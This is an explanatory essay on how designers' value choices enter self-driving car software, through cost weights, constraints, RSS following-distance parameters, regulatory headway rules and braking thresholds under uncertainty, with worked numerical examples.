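# Ethical Trade-offs in Self-Driving Car Software and the Values of Its Designers

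## How does driving software turn priorities into behaviour?

An automated vehicle is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates. Some need a human to watch the road and take over if necessary, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, dates the first field tests on public roads to 1994, when Daimler-Benz and the Bundeswehr's university in Munich tested cars in Europe. By 2010, Google's fleet of seven cars had driven more than 140,000 miles.

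Software cannot follow an instruction such as "keep a sensible distance" until somebody replaces "sensible" with a number. Traffic law contains many such words. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text from which American states adapt their traffic laws, requires a "reasonable and prudent" gap to the vehicle ahead. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a developer has to turn that phrase into a figure the car can regulate. A larger figure protects the people in front but makes the passengers' journey a little longer, so whoever picks it sets a priority between them, perhaps without noticing. That person is a designer in the sense used here, which covers anyone with a say in how the car should behave. A designer may be an engineer, a manager or a lawyer, while the coder who types in the figure may have had no say.

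### From sensors to steering

Driving software runs through the same loop many times a second: sensing, prediction, planning, control.

Sensing software turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The list is never certain. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines software that reports 90% confidence that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and 98% confidence that the car's blind spot is clear. Someone has to set the confidence level at which the rest of the software treats the object as a person.

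The prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Designers choose how far ahead it looks and how unlikely a movement must be before the software ignores it. A pedestrian at the kerb could always step out, but a car that allowed for this every time would have to drive very slowly through towns.

The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. According to D'Amato and colleagues, it usually plans about ten seconds ahead and searches for the best path under a set of limits and penalties. Their source is a 2017 paper by Thornton and colleagues, *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. The planner contains most of the numbers that people choose. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into brake, throttle and steering commands, measures how the car moves and corrects any difference from the plan. Its numbers include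 caps on how hard the car may brake or accelerate.

Anyone can look at such numbers in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from comma.ai that a human must supervise. The module that governs speed, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, keeps acceleration between limits that include two fixed values, ACCEL_MIN and ACCEL_MAX, and sets the planner's weights according to a "personality" that the driver selects. Some developers instead train a system to reproduce recorded human driving, so its priorities come from the recordings rather than from an explicit formula of this kind.

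### Costs, weights and constraints

Two Stanford engineers have given an unusually plain account of how a planner sets one aim against another. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from optimal control, a technique that mathematicians first developed for rockets. The engineer writes a cost function, a formula that scores each candidate path by adding up weighted penalties, and the software looks for the commands that give the lowest score. Suppose the only aim is to keep to a desired line, say the middle of the lane. The software takes N moments over the next few seconds, predicts the car's distance from the line at each of them (the error, *e*), squares these errors and adds them up:

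$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2$$

Squaring makes one large departure cost more than several small ones of the same total length. A car that minimised this sum alone would jerk the wheel to cancel every small error, so Gerdes and Thornton add a second penalty, on changes in the steering angle δ from one moment to the next:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left|\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)\right|$$

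The weights $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how much each penalty counts relative to the other. In an invented example, path A follows the line closely, with squared errors of 0.1 in total and steering changes of 0.6, while path B drifts a little, with 0.5 and 0.2. If $C_1$ is 1 and $C_2$ is 0.5, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.6, so the car takes A, which has the lower penalty. If $C_2$ rises to 2, A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.9, so the car takes B. The choice switches at $C_2 = 1$. A weight may reflect a real effect, such as wear on the steering motor, but Gerdes and Thornton say that engineers also use weights simply as tuning knobs. If engineers add one penalty for passing close to a cyclist and another for lost time, the same arithmetic trades the cyclist's clearance against the passenger's time.

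Some aims work poorly as penalties in a sum. A designer could make the penalty for hitting a pedestrian a million times the penalty for turning the wheel, but when penalties differ by orders of magnitude, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. Gerdes and Thornton therefore prefer to write such an aim as a constraint, a limit on the paths the planner may choose. Engine power, braking capacity and turning radius are constraints imposed by physics, but a designer can also write a lane marking as a constraint, in the same mathematical form.

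A hard constraint removes every path that crosses a set limit, however well the path scores otherwise. If hard constraints remove all the paths, the problem has no solution, but the car must still do something. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which holds as long as some path satisfies it. When none does, the software replaces the prohibition with a very high penalty, and the planner chooses the path that violates the constraint least. Designers give constraints different penalties to set the order in which the car will violate them.

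Engineers are still extending this way of planning. *Towards Scalable Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Kim, 2026), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, is about the version that solves the problem again at each step as new measurements arrive.

### Outcomes and rules

Gerdes and Thornton's main idea is that cost functions and constraints correspond to two old families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, as a cost function does when it compares outcomes and selects the best. Deontology judges an act by whether it keeps to certain duties or rules, even where breaking one would turn out better, so it corresponds to a constraint, which rules out a kind of act whatever the gain. Once somebody has stated a moral principle as a cost or a rule, an engineer can put it into a controller alongside goals such as smooth steering. The correspondence does not determine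 which principle to state or how much weight to give it.

Neither device is enough alone. A car that relied only on costs, with a formula that totals the damage to everybody, might injure its own passenger in a crash to spare others, and few people would buy it. If the designer weights the passenger heavily instead, the formula may rate hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting another car, because the collision would harm the passenger less. Goodall also pointed out that a car that minimised injury would, given the choice, hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which penalises people for protecting themselves. Working from sensor data, the software may also misclassify an object altogether or have no information about a person's posture or which way she faces, so a fine calculation of injuries would rest largely on guesswork.

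Rules alone also fail because they can forbid ordinary driving or conflict with each other. Goodall's 2014 paper applies the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics literally, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm. A car following that law could not brake sharply to avoid a collision, because braking might give the passengers whiplash, and it might never leave the driveway, since all traffic carries some risk. Designers can add exceptions, but each added rule makes a conflict more likely. If "never cross the double yellow line" and "never collide" are both hard constraints, a car that could escape a crash only by crossing the line has no permitted path.

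Gerdes and Thornton end by combining constraints with weighted costs. Avoiding collisions is a constraint, ranked so that pedestrians and cyclists come first, then other vehicles, then objects. Mobility and traffic law are weighted costs. To apply the ranking, the software only has to sort objects into classes, but Gerdes and Thornton accept that the total result will sometimes be worse, for instance when the car wrecks expensive property to spare a pedestrian a bruise. They draw on virtue ethics, which considers the character a good agent shows in a role, to set the weights. For example, an automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, and an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin around pedestrians.

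Goodall found a weakness in the ranking. Under it, a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a crash with another vehicle, even if braking would reduce the crash to a mild bump. The objection applies to any ranking that counts collisions without regard to their severity and odds. A designer could fix this by also penalising impact speed, but that would bring back the estimates of harm that the ranking had avoided.

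Gerdes has since moved further towards rules. The first principle of his work with D'Amato and other colleagues is a duty of care to every road user. The software may not breach that duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. This scheme still needs numbers to set three envelopes around the car. The outermost marks where other people's movements begin to worsen the ride, and a manufacturer may shape it to suit its brand's driving style. The middle envelope marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks the zone of actual collision. Designers can also cause harm by setting the middle envelope too wide, because the car may then reject an available evasive manoeuvre.

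### The blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton combine costs and constraints in a simulation. A car using the path-and-steering formula above drives on a straight two-lane road with a shoulder on the right, and an obstacle blocks its lane. The car can brake to a stop, pull left into the oncoming lane, or pull right onto the shoulder.

With both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. This may be the safest result for that one car, but the passenger can't continue the trip, and the stopped car adds to the obstruction for everybody behind. Thornton described the same setting to the technology magazine New Atlas: "We can treat that as a very harsh, strict constraint", she said, and the vehicle then has to come to a complete stop.

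With soft boundaries, the outcome depends on the weights. Where overtaking is legal, the designer can set a low penalty for crossing the centre line while keeping the ban on collisions absolute, and the car passes on the left when nothing is coming. Where the car can't see far enough ahead to be sure of that, the designer can keep the centre-line penalty high and set a lower one for the right-hand boundary, so that the car passes along the shoulder. The designer can allow this at speed, to keep traffic moving, or only after the car has stopped and found no other way on. Gerdes and Thornton call their examples far from complete, and they do not argue that one setting is right for every road. They do show that the same car, with the same sensors, will stop, pass left or pass right depending on the weights a person chooses.

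Design choices also affected how a real test car drove in Thornton's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, in which the car passed an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. Users can adjust the figures too, not only designers. *Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation* (Pickering, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates cars that keep virtual boundaries between each other and gives the user a setting to adjust those boundaries. The paper grounds this scheme in deontological ethics, but a rule whose width the user can change is somewhat closer to a weight.

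### Choice, limit or fault

A bystander who sees an automated vehicle stopped behind a parked van cannot tell why it has stopped. A designer may have made the lane boundary a hard constraint, which is a value choice, and a different setting would produce different behaviour. The van may instead be hiding the oncoming lane from the sensors, so that no setting would make it safe to pull out. That is a technical limit, and overcoming it requires a better sensor or a better vantage point. It is also possible that a sensor has failed and the software is detecting oncoming traffic on an empty road, in which case the behaviour is a malfunction and not evidence of anyone's priorities.

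Goodall's 2014 paper separates crashes caused by failed hardware or software from those that would happen even to a car in perfect working order. People often confuse the two after a crash. His example of the second kind is a car waiting at a traffic light, surrounded by queued traffic, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. No setting would let the car avoid a collision altogether.

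Limits do create choices, though. Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, observes that a car going faster than walking pace cannot be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second. Physics determines the stopping distance, but how fast to pass a row of parked cars is a decision about safety and other people's time. Goodall (2017), in the lecture slides *Risk Management*, proposes separating the factual estimates from the value judgements. Engineers and other experts should estimate the probabilities, while elected officials, regulators and juries should decide how bad to consider each outcome. A planner's code can contain both kinds of number, and a reader may have no way to tell them apart.

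### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Public argument about the ethics of automated vehicles has mostly concerned dramatic crashes modelled on the trolley problem. In that problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs out in front of a tunnel and the car must hit either the child or the wall. Basl and Behrends remark in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for such accidents has dominated public and academic discussion. The best-known survey, MIT's Moral Machine, asked people to choose between pairs of crashes in which different characters die.

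Goodall (2016) grants that trolley problems have uses but lists what they leave out. Real drivers seldom have exactly two options, outcomes are rarely certain, and sensors give probabilities. Most people will never face such a choice, but they constantly decide how much room to leave a pedestrian and where to position the car in its lane, and each decision carries a small risk of a crash. When software makes these decisions for many cars, a slight imbalance in risk leads to actual crashes.

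He proposes to treat driving as risk management. Risk in this sense is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the harm it would do. His 2014 paper had already written the sum for a candidate path X, with *s* for the severity of each possible outcome *x* and P for its probability:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Goodall reproduces a Google patent with a worked example from ordinary traffic. An automated vehicle waits behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view but carry some risk.

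| What could go wrong | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle coming up in the left lane hits the car | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car loses what its camera now shows | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car loses what another sensor now shows | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
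| Move upsets a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The four crash risks add up to 6.5. If the car is due to turn right, disrupting that turn adds 50. This makes the turn a much stronger reason to stay in the lane than all the possible collisions together, even though hitting a pedestrian counts in the table as 2,000 times worse than disrupting a turn. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples, but they show why he likes the method. After a crash, an investigator can read such a table, find the figure that determined the decision, and have it changed.

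When the philosopher Himmelreich began working with engineers at Stanford, he expected to discuss whose life a car should save, but the lab meetings were about how it should approach a crosswalk. He argues that the crosswalk question matters because of scale. One driver's habits at crosswalks make little difference to a city, but a setting in widely used software governs every car that runs it, and in this way, as he puts it, "algorithms become policy". Small changes in how cars accelerate and brake would likewise alter energy use and pollution across a whole country.

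In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies to both of them. Himmelreich had argued that a car in a true dilemma would probably lack the control to choose, because a car slow enough to choose is probably slow enough to avoid the dilemma. Keeling is willing to grant this for the sake of argument, but he thinks an imaginary crash can still isolate what makes an act right or wrong, just as the ideal gas law tells us about real gases although no gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an automated vehicle could save the crowd by driving into him and killing him. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do it. Keeling thinks it is surely permissible for the car to brake instead, so minimising harm cannot be its only moral aim.

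He answers Goodall's point about uncertainty by arguing that one must settle what is valuable before working out an expected value. In terms of the sum above, crash dilemmas are relevant to *s* but not to P. He concedes that algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return a verdict assume knowledge no car has, and he does not defend them. He also agrees that the values in the software need broad public acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough to make them right.

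Goodall and Keeling disagree less than their titles suggest, since Goodall himself uses the helmet case to test a rule. Keeling's defence works for deciding which considerations belong in the formula, but it helps little in deciding how much weight to give them. A designer who has decided that killing is worse than letting die still does not know how much a car should slow down for a pedestrian who will probably stay on the kerb.

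## What is traded off in a following distance?

A self-driving car's software must set how far to stay behind the vehicle ahead. Engineers usually express this distance as a time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), one second of headway is a gap of 30 metres.

### Headways in use

According to Goodall's lecture slides, most driver-education courses recommend a following distance of 2 to 4 seconds, and the French rule is enough distance to avoid a crash, or 2 seconds. The slides list settings from 1 to 3.6 seconds for Audi's adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for the vehicle ahead while a human supervises. At 30 m/s, that range is 30 to 108 metres. The driver chooses the setting, and the shortest is half the French figure.

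The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car controls its own speed and steering once the driver switches the system on. It applies at speeds up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. For cars, the minimum headway rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h. For lorries and buses, it rises from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds over the same range. Above 60 km/h, the regulation gives no figure, and the car must keep the minimum set by local traffic rules. Some rules don't give a number either, such as the Swiss ordinance on automated driving, ASTRA's *Verordnung automatisiertes Fahren*, which requires an "appropriate" distance from other road users.

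How lawyers interpret the rules on following distance can change the capacity of a road. One American doctrine, assured clear distance ahead, requires drivers to be able to stop within their range of vision. Goodall cites a 2016 study by Le Vine and colleagues that calculated the doctrine's effect on automated vehicles. Under a strict interpretation, the cars keep 2.21 to 2.63 seconds apart and a lane carries 1,367 vehicles an hour. If the software may assume how the vehicle ahead will stop, the cars keep 0.29 to 0.88 seconds apart and the lane carries 4,108 vehicles an hour.

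### Mobileye's formula

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers, has published a way to derive the following distance from stated assumptions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls this method Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. It turns that duty into five rules that software can check, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

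That rule cannot be applied from the two cars' current speeds alone. Automatic emergency braking usually acts when the time to collision, the gap divided by the difference in speed, falls below one or two seconds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a later paper on driver assistance by the same three authors, gives an extreme case. If a car travelling at 10 m/s follows one travelling at 9.99 m/s, a two-second threshold does not trigger the brakes until the gap is 2 centimetres.

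RSS works from a bad case instead. Two cars travel the same way along a straight lane, and the lead car suddenly brakes hard. The following car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes no harder than it must. The formula uses these quantities:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the following (rear) car and the lead (front) car.
- $\rho$ is the following car's response time.
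- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most the following car may accelerate during the response time.
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least it must brake after that, until it stops.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking by the lead car that the model allows for.

During the response time, the following car covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, which gives the rest of its travel and all of the lead car's. The gap must cover the difference between the two totals:

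$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the following car brakes less hard than the lead car. Once their speeds are equal, the lead car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks, so the cars are closest either at the start or when both have stopped.

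A car whose gap falls below $d_{\min}$ must start braking within $\rho$ seconds, at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder, and continue until it regains the safe gap or stops. The model calls this a proper response. Each response ends without a collision, so by induction the car never hits the one ahead, provided the lead car stays within its braking limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the lengthwise part of the model with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. The dispute about RSS is therefore over its parameter values.

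### One lane at 30 m/s

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s. The following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and the lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the following car then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the terms are 15, 0.4, 124.0 and −56.3 metres, which add up to a gap of about 83 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the third term drops to 82.7 metres and the gap halves to about 42 metres.

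The table adds three variations. Its last column gives the number of 4.5-metre cars that would pass in an hour if every car kept exactly this gap. Real traffic would not reach that number.

| Following car brakes at least | Lead car brakes at most | Response time | Gap | Headway | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 83 m | 2.8 s | 1,230 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 42 m | 1.4 s | 2,330 |
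| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 53 m | 1.8 s | 1,880 |
| 6 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 0.5 s | 61 m | 2.0 s | 1,660 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1.92 s | 113 m | 3.8 s | 920 |

The first gap lies within the advice that learner drivers get, while the second is well below it. Both satisfy the same theorem.

### Who gains and who loses

A long gap delays the passengers of the following car very little. In steady traffic, a car 83 metres behind the one ahead passes a given point 1.4 seconds later than it would at 42 metres. The longer gap lets their car brake more gently and makes the people in the lead car less likely to be struck.

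The longer gap causes more delay for people further back. If 2,000 vehicles an hour want to use the lane, it can carry them all with the shorter gap, but with the longer one about 770 vehicles join a queue every hour. The people in that queue may be driving cars with quite different software.

Following distance also matters to the driver immediately behind, because it affects how hard the automated vehicle brakes. A car that keeps 42 metres may have to brake at 6 m/s² where a car with 83 metres could manage with 4, and a human close behind has to match it. RSS gives that human little protection, since the front car's only duty towards the car behind is not to brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule that the front car should speed up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind. They rejected it because the car might at the same moment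 have to brake for a vehicle ahead, so the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, whereas RSS checks them in pairs. Their reason was computational, but it leaves the following driver with more of the risk. Their 2018 proposal for human-driven cars protects the driver behind better, because the system brakes early and limits how abruptly the braking builds up, so that nobody is surprised.

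A driver who cuts into the middle of an 83-metre gap has about 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds, on either side, compared with 19 metres, or 0.6 seconds, in a 42-metre gap. Long gaps therefore help people who need to merge or reach an exit, but each car that moves in makes the automated vehicle drop back again, which delays its passengers and the traffic behind. Under RSS, if two cars are already too close lengthwise and one then moves sideways into the other's path, that car must stop moving sideways. Similarly, the UN regulation requires an automated vehicle to avoid hitting a lead car that brakes with full force, unless that car had cut in and taken away the minimum gap. If a cut-in does not lead to such an emergency, the automated vehicle should restore its distance at the next opportunity without braking harshly.

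When the automated vehicle changes lanes, the regulation allows it to leave a one-second gap to a vehicle behind that is travelling at the same speed or slower. At 60 km/h that is 16.7 metres, 10 metres less than the automated vehicle must keep from a vehicle ahead. The driver behind can drop back afterwards, but has to deal with the shorter gap until then.

Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal in August 2024 that 99% of the moral questions about these vehicles concern how much speed to give up for safety. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) reports his view that adjusting the parameters between speed and safety can make the driving anywhere from too reckless to too cautious. He is right that one setting can do this, but a single scale describes following distance poorly, because the passengers gain most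 of the safety from a longer gap while other people lose most of the time.

### Who picks the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that their parameters are a compromise. A high value for $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ allows for harder braking by the car ahead, but it makes the following car more defensive. With an infinite value, the following car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the worked example, that means a following distance of 98 metres, even if the following car brakes at 6 m/s². They therefore argue that regulators should set the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another.

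Regulators have settled few of these assumptions. In January 2022, the engineering association IEEE (2022) found only two in regulations anywhere. The UN rules for automated lane keeping treated any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and Germany let developers assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The German limit is the third row of the table and adds 11 metres to the gap.

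IEEE's own standard, IEEE 2846, came out that April. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the assumptions that a developer's safety model must include about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". When a car follows another, the standard requires an upper limit on the lead vehicle's braking. If there is also a road user behind, the calculation must include limits on that road user's response time, acceleration and braking. The standard gives these limits as symbols, without numbers. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), sets out approaches for finding and validating values, but it also leaves the choice to the developer. The group's project page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, puts sensing and prediction errors outside the standard's scope.

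The documentation for Intel's free RSS software library explains how engineers chose the default values. Its *Parameter Discussion* takes the two braking limits, 4 and 8 m/s², from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, although modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². The response time is 1 second for the automated vehicle and 2 seconds for everyone else, and the acceleration limit is 3.5 m/s². At 30 m/s, these defaults require a gap of 116 metres. At 50 km/h they require 41 metres, while German drivers usually leave 25 metres, half the speedometer reading. Intel describes the values as open to discussion and regulation, and concedes that they may need adjusting to allow reasonable driving.

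### Fitting the numbers to real traffic

Researchers have tried to take the values from recorded driving instead. Elli (2021) used an algorithm to search for parameters that bring the RSS gap as near as possible to the gaps people kept in uneventful traffic, with added conditions drawn from near-crashes. A related paper, *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (2021), evaluated a calibrated model on driving in Los Angeles. Elli's fit gave a response time of 1.92 seconds, which Elli then replaced with 0.5, an assumed figure for an automated vehicle. In the worked example, this shortens the gap from 113 metres to 42. If a car reacts faster than a person, it could keep the human distance and be safer, but entering 0.5 in the formula uses the whole advantage to shorten the gap.

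Recent work mostly tries to make the model less cautious. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following* (2025), from Tongji University, finds RSS overly conservative. It revises the safe-distance formula, including the term for maximum acceleration, and tests the result on car-following data recorded in Shanghai. The original formula assumes that the following car accelerates during the response. If the car in the example held its speed instead, it would need 34 metres rather than 42. Intel's engineers had considered a similar reduction and rejected it, because a car can gain speed unintentionally, for example downhill. Also, if the formula became a regulation, the distance would apply whether or not acceleration was intended.

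*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other road users will move, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers acceleration and braking limits from their recorded paths. This makes its predictions more realistic but would be riskier as a basis for a following distance, because a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard for a child. Whether RSS is too cautious also depends on its use. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative and considers this desirable in a deployed car, but replaces them with distances at the limit of what is physically possible when searching for difficult test cases.

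Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *VLM-CASE* that no single group of settings suits every road surface, because settings cautious enough for ice make a car crawl on dry asphalt, while settings tuned to asphalt are unsafe on ice. Their system uses a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to label the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the front-camera image every two seconds. A fixed mapping turns the labels into a friction coefficient and a measure of visibility, which widen or narrow the car's limits. In simulation, the system completed every trial and outperformed a conventional controller. People still choose the friction value for "wet" and the extra distance for fog, so a designer has more numbers to set in the adaptive version.

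### Blame and harm

Critics have long objected that RSS keeps a car free of blame without minimising harm. The 2017 paper gives them some support. No car can guarantee that it will avoid every accident, since others may drive into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that is never part of the cause. Their distance formula has no term for injury or impact speed, unlike the risk sum that Goodall proposed. It classes any gap below the minimum as "dangerous", whether it is one metre too short or thirty, and any gap above the minimum as "safe".

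The choice of parameters also affects who is at fault. The car that keeps 42 metres does so because its designer allowed for lead-car braking of up to 8 m/s². If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², and the following car does no better than the model requires, the following car hits the stopped lead car at about 42 km/h. The following car has complied with every rule, while the lead car has exceeded a braking limit that its driver may never have heard of. A designer who lowers $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ gets shorter gaps but more crashes of this kind, and under the model none of them are the following car's fault.

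In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep hitting it from behind. It might never be at fault and still have twice the crash rate of a human driver, and he asks whether anyone would call that safer. A real case looks similar but proves little. According to Goodall's slides, other vehicles struck Google's cars from behind in 7 of 12 crashes in the 19 months before February 2016. He lists unexpected braking as one explanation but notes that the rate may be normal for suburban streets.

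Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, answered the objection soon after the model appeared. He writes in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017) that human judgment "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". A green light does not entitle an RSS car to hit a vehicle blocking the junction. The fifth rule goes further and requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even if somebody else created the danger. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears ahead. The car must swerve into the next lane if that lane is clear, whatever the lane markings.

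The car is not allowed to cause a second, milder collision to escape a worse one. Shashua defends this rule by arguing that severity is subjective and that the software may miss something decisive, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. He adds that if society wanted such trades, Mobileye could include them through "blame transitivity", which would assign blame for the whole chain of crashes to whoever started it.

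This answers the charge that an RSS car would let an avoidable crash happen. The other charge, that the model does not seek the least harm, is true, but this gives a reason for that choice. The reason is weaker for following distances than for swerving, because we can tell that a rear-end crash at 42 km/h is worse than one at 10 km/h without knowing who is in the back seat. Critics have also found problems with how the model assigns responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points to cases in which somebody benefits when a car departs from its proper response. An example would be a following car that, to spare the driver behind it, brakes more gently than the model requires.

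Shashua also reports that Mobileye checked RSS against a US government typology of 37 crash scenarios, covering 99.4% of some six million crashes, and found none in which RSS assigned blame in a way that contradicted common sense. This is good evidence about how RSS assigns fault, but it doesn't show how many people get hurt, which was Koopman's question.

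## When should the car brake for something it is not sure about?

The formula for a safe following distance assumes that there is a vehicle ahead, but often the software can only estimate whether there is one. A dark patch in a camera image may be a fallen pedestrian or a shadow, and a radar echo may come from a stopped car or from a metal sign above the road. If the car brakes for every such signal, it will often brake for nothing. This is false braking, which many drivers call phantom braking. If the car brakes only when an obstacle is nearly certain, it will sometimes hit somebody. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, but with any given system a designer can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

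How sure a car must be before it acts can depend on what is at stake. *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) suggests that a car might need to be surer the way is clear before crossing a double yellow line to avoid a plastic bag than before crossing one to avoid a fallen pedestrian.

### A rule for braking

Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. Suppose for now that a correct decision costs nothing. If the car brakes, it makes a mistake with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. If it drives on, the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is the better choice when driving on has the higher expected cost:

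$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold probability for braking depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false stop. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and if it is 100 times worse, the threshold rises to 1/101, or about 1%.

Both thresholds are so low that most of the braking for doubtful objects will be needless, even when the rule works perfectly. Suppose, in an invented example, that a fleet records 111,000 doubtful detections:

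| Probability that the hazard is real | Detections | Real hazards | Needless stops if the cars brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100,000 | 50 | 99,950 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

With a threshold of 1%, the cars brake only for the detections in the bottom row, making 950 needless stops and missing 100 real hazards. With a threshold of 0.1%, they also brake for those in the middle row, which cuts the misses to 50 but raises the needless stops to 10,900. That is 199 more needless stops for each extra hazard avoided. The lower threshold is better if a miss is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, but not if it is 100 times worse.

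The rule needs accurate probabilities. If the software assigns a probability of 0.01% to hazards that are real one time in ten, the car will not brake, however carefully someone has chosen $C_{\text{false}}$ and $C_{\text{miss}}$. The assumption that correct decisions cause no harm matters much less. A hard stop can hurt passengers even when the hazard is real, but counting that harm changes the threshold only to $C_{\text{false}}/C_{\text{miss}}$, which is still about 0.1% when $C_{\text{miss}}$ is 1,000 times $C_{\text{false}}$.

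Sometimes the car is too close to avoid the crash, and braking can only make it less severe. The designer should then replace $C_{\text{miss}}$ with the harm that braking would prevent, which is smaller but not zero. The car can also wait for more measurements before deciding whether to brake. Waiting improves the estimate, but at 40 mph the car travels about 18 metres every second, and it may need that distance to stop.

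### Why the ratio is an ethical judgement

Recorded drives can show whether the probabilities are accurate, but not how many needless stops are worth one injured pedestrian.

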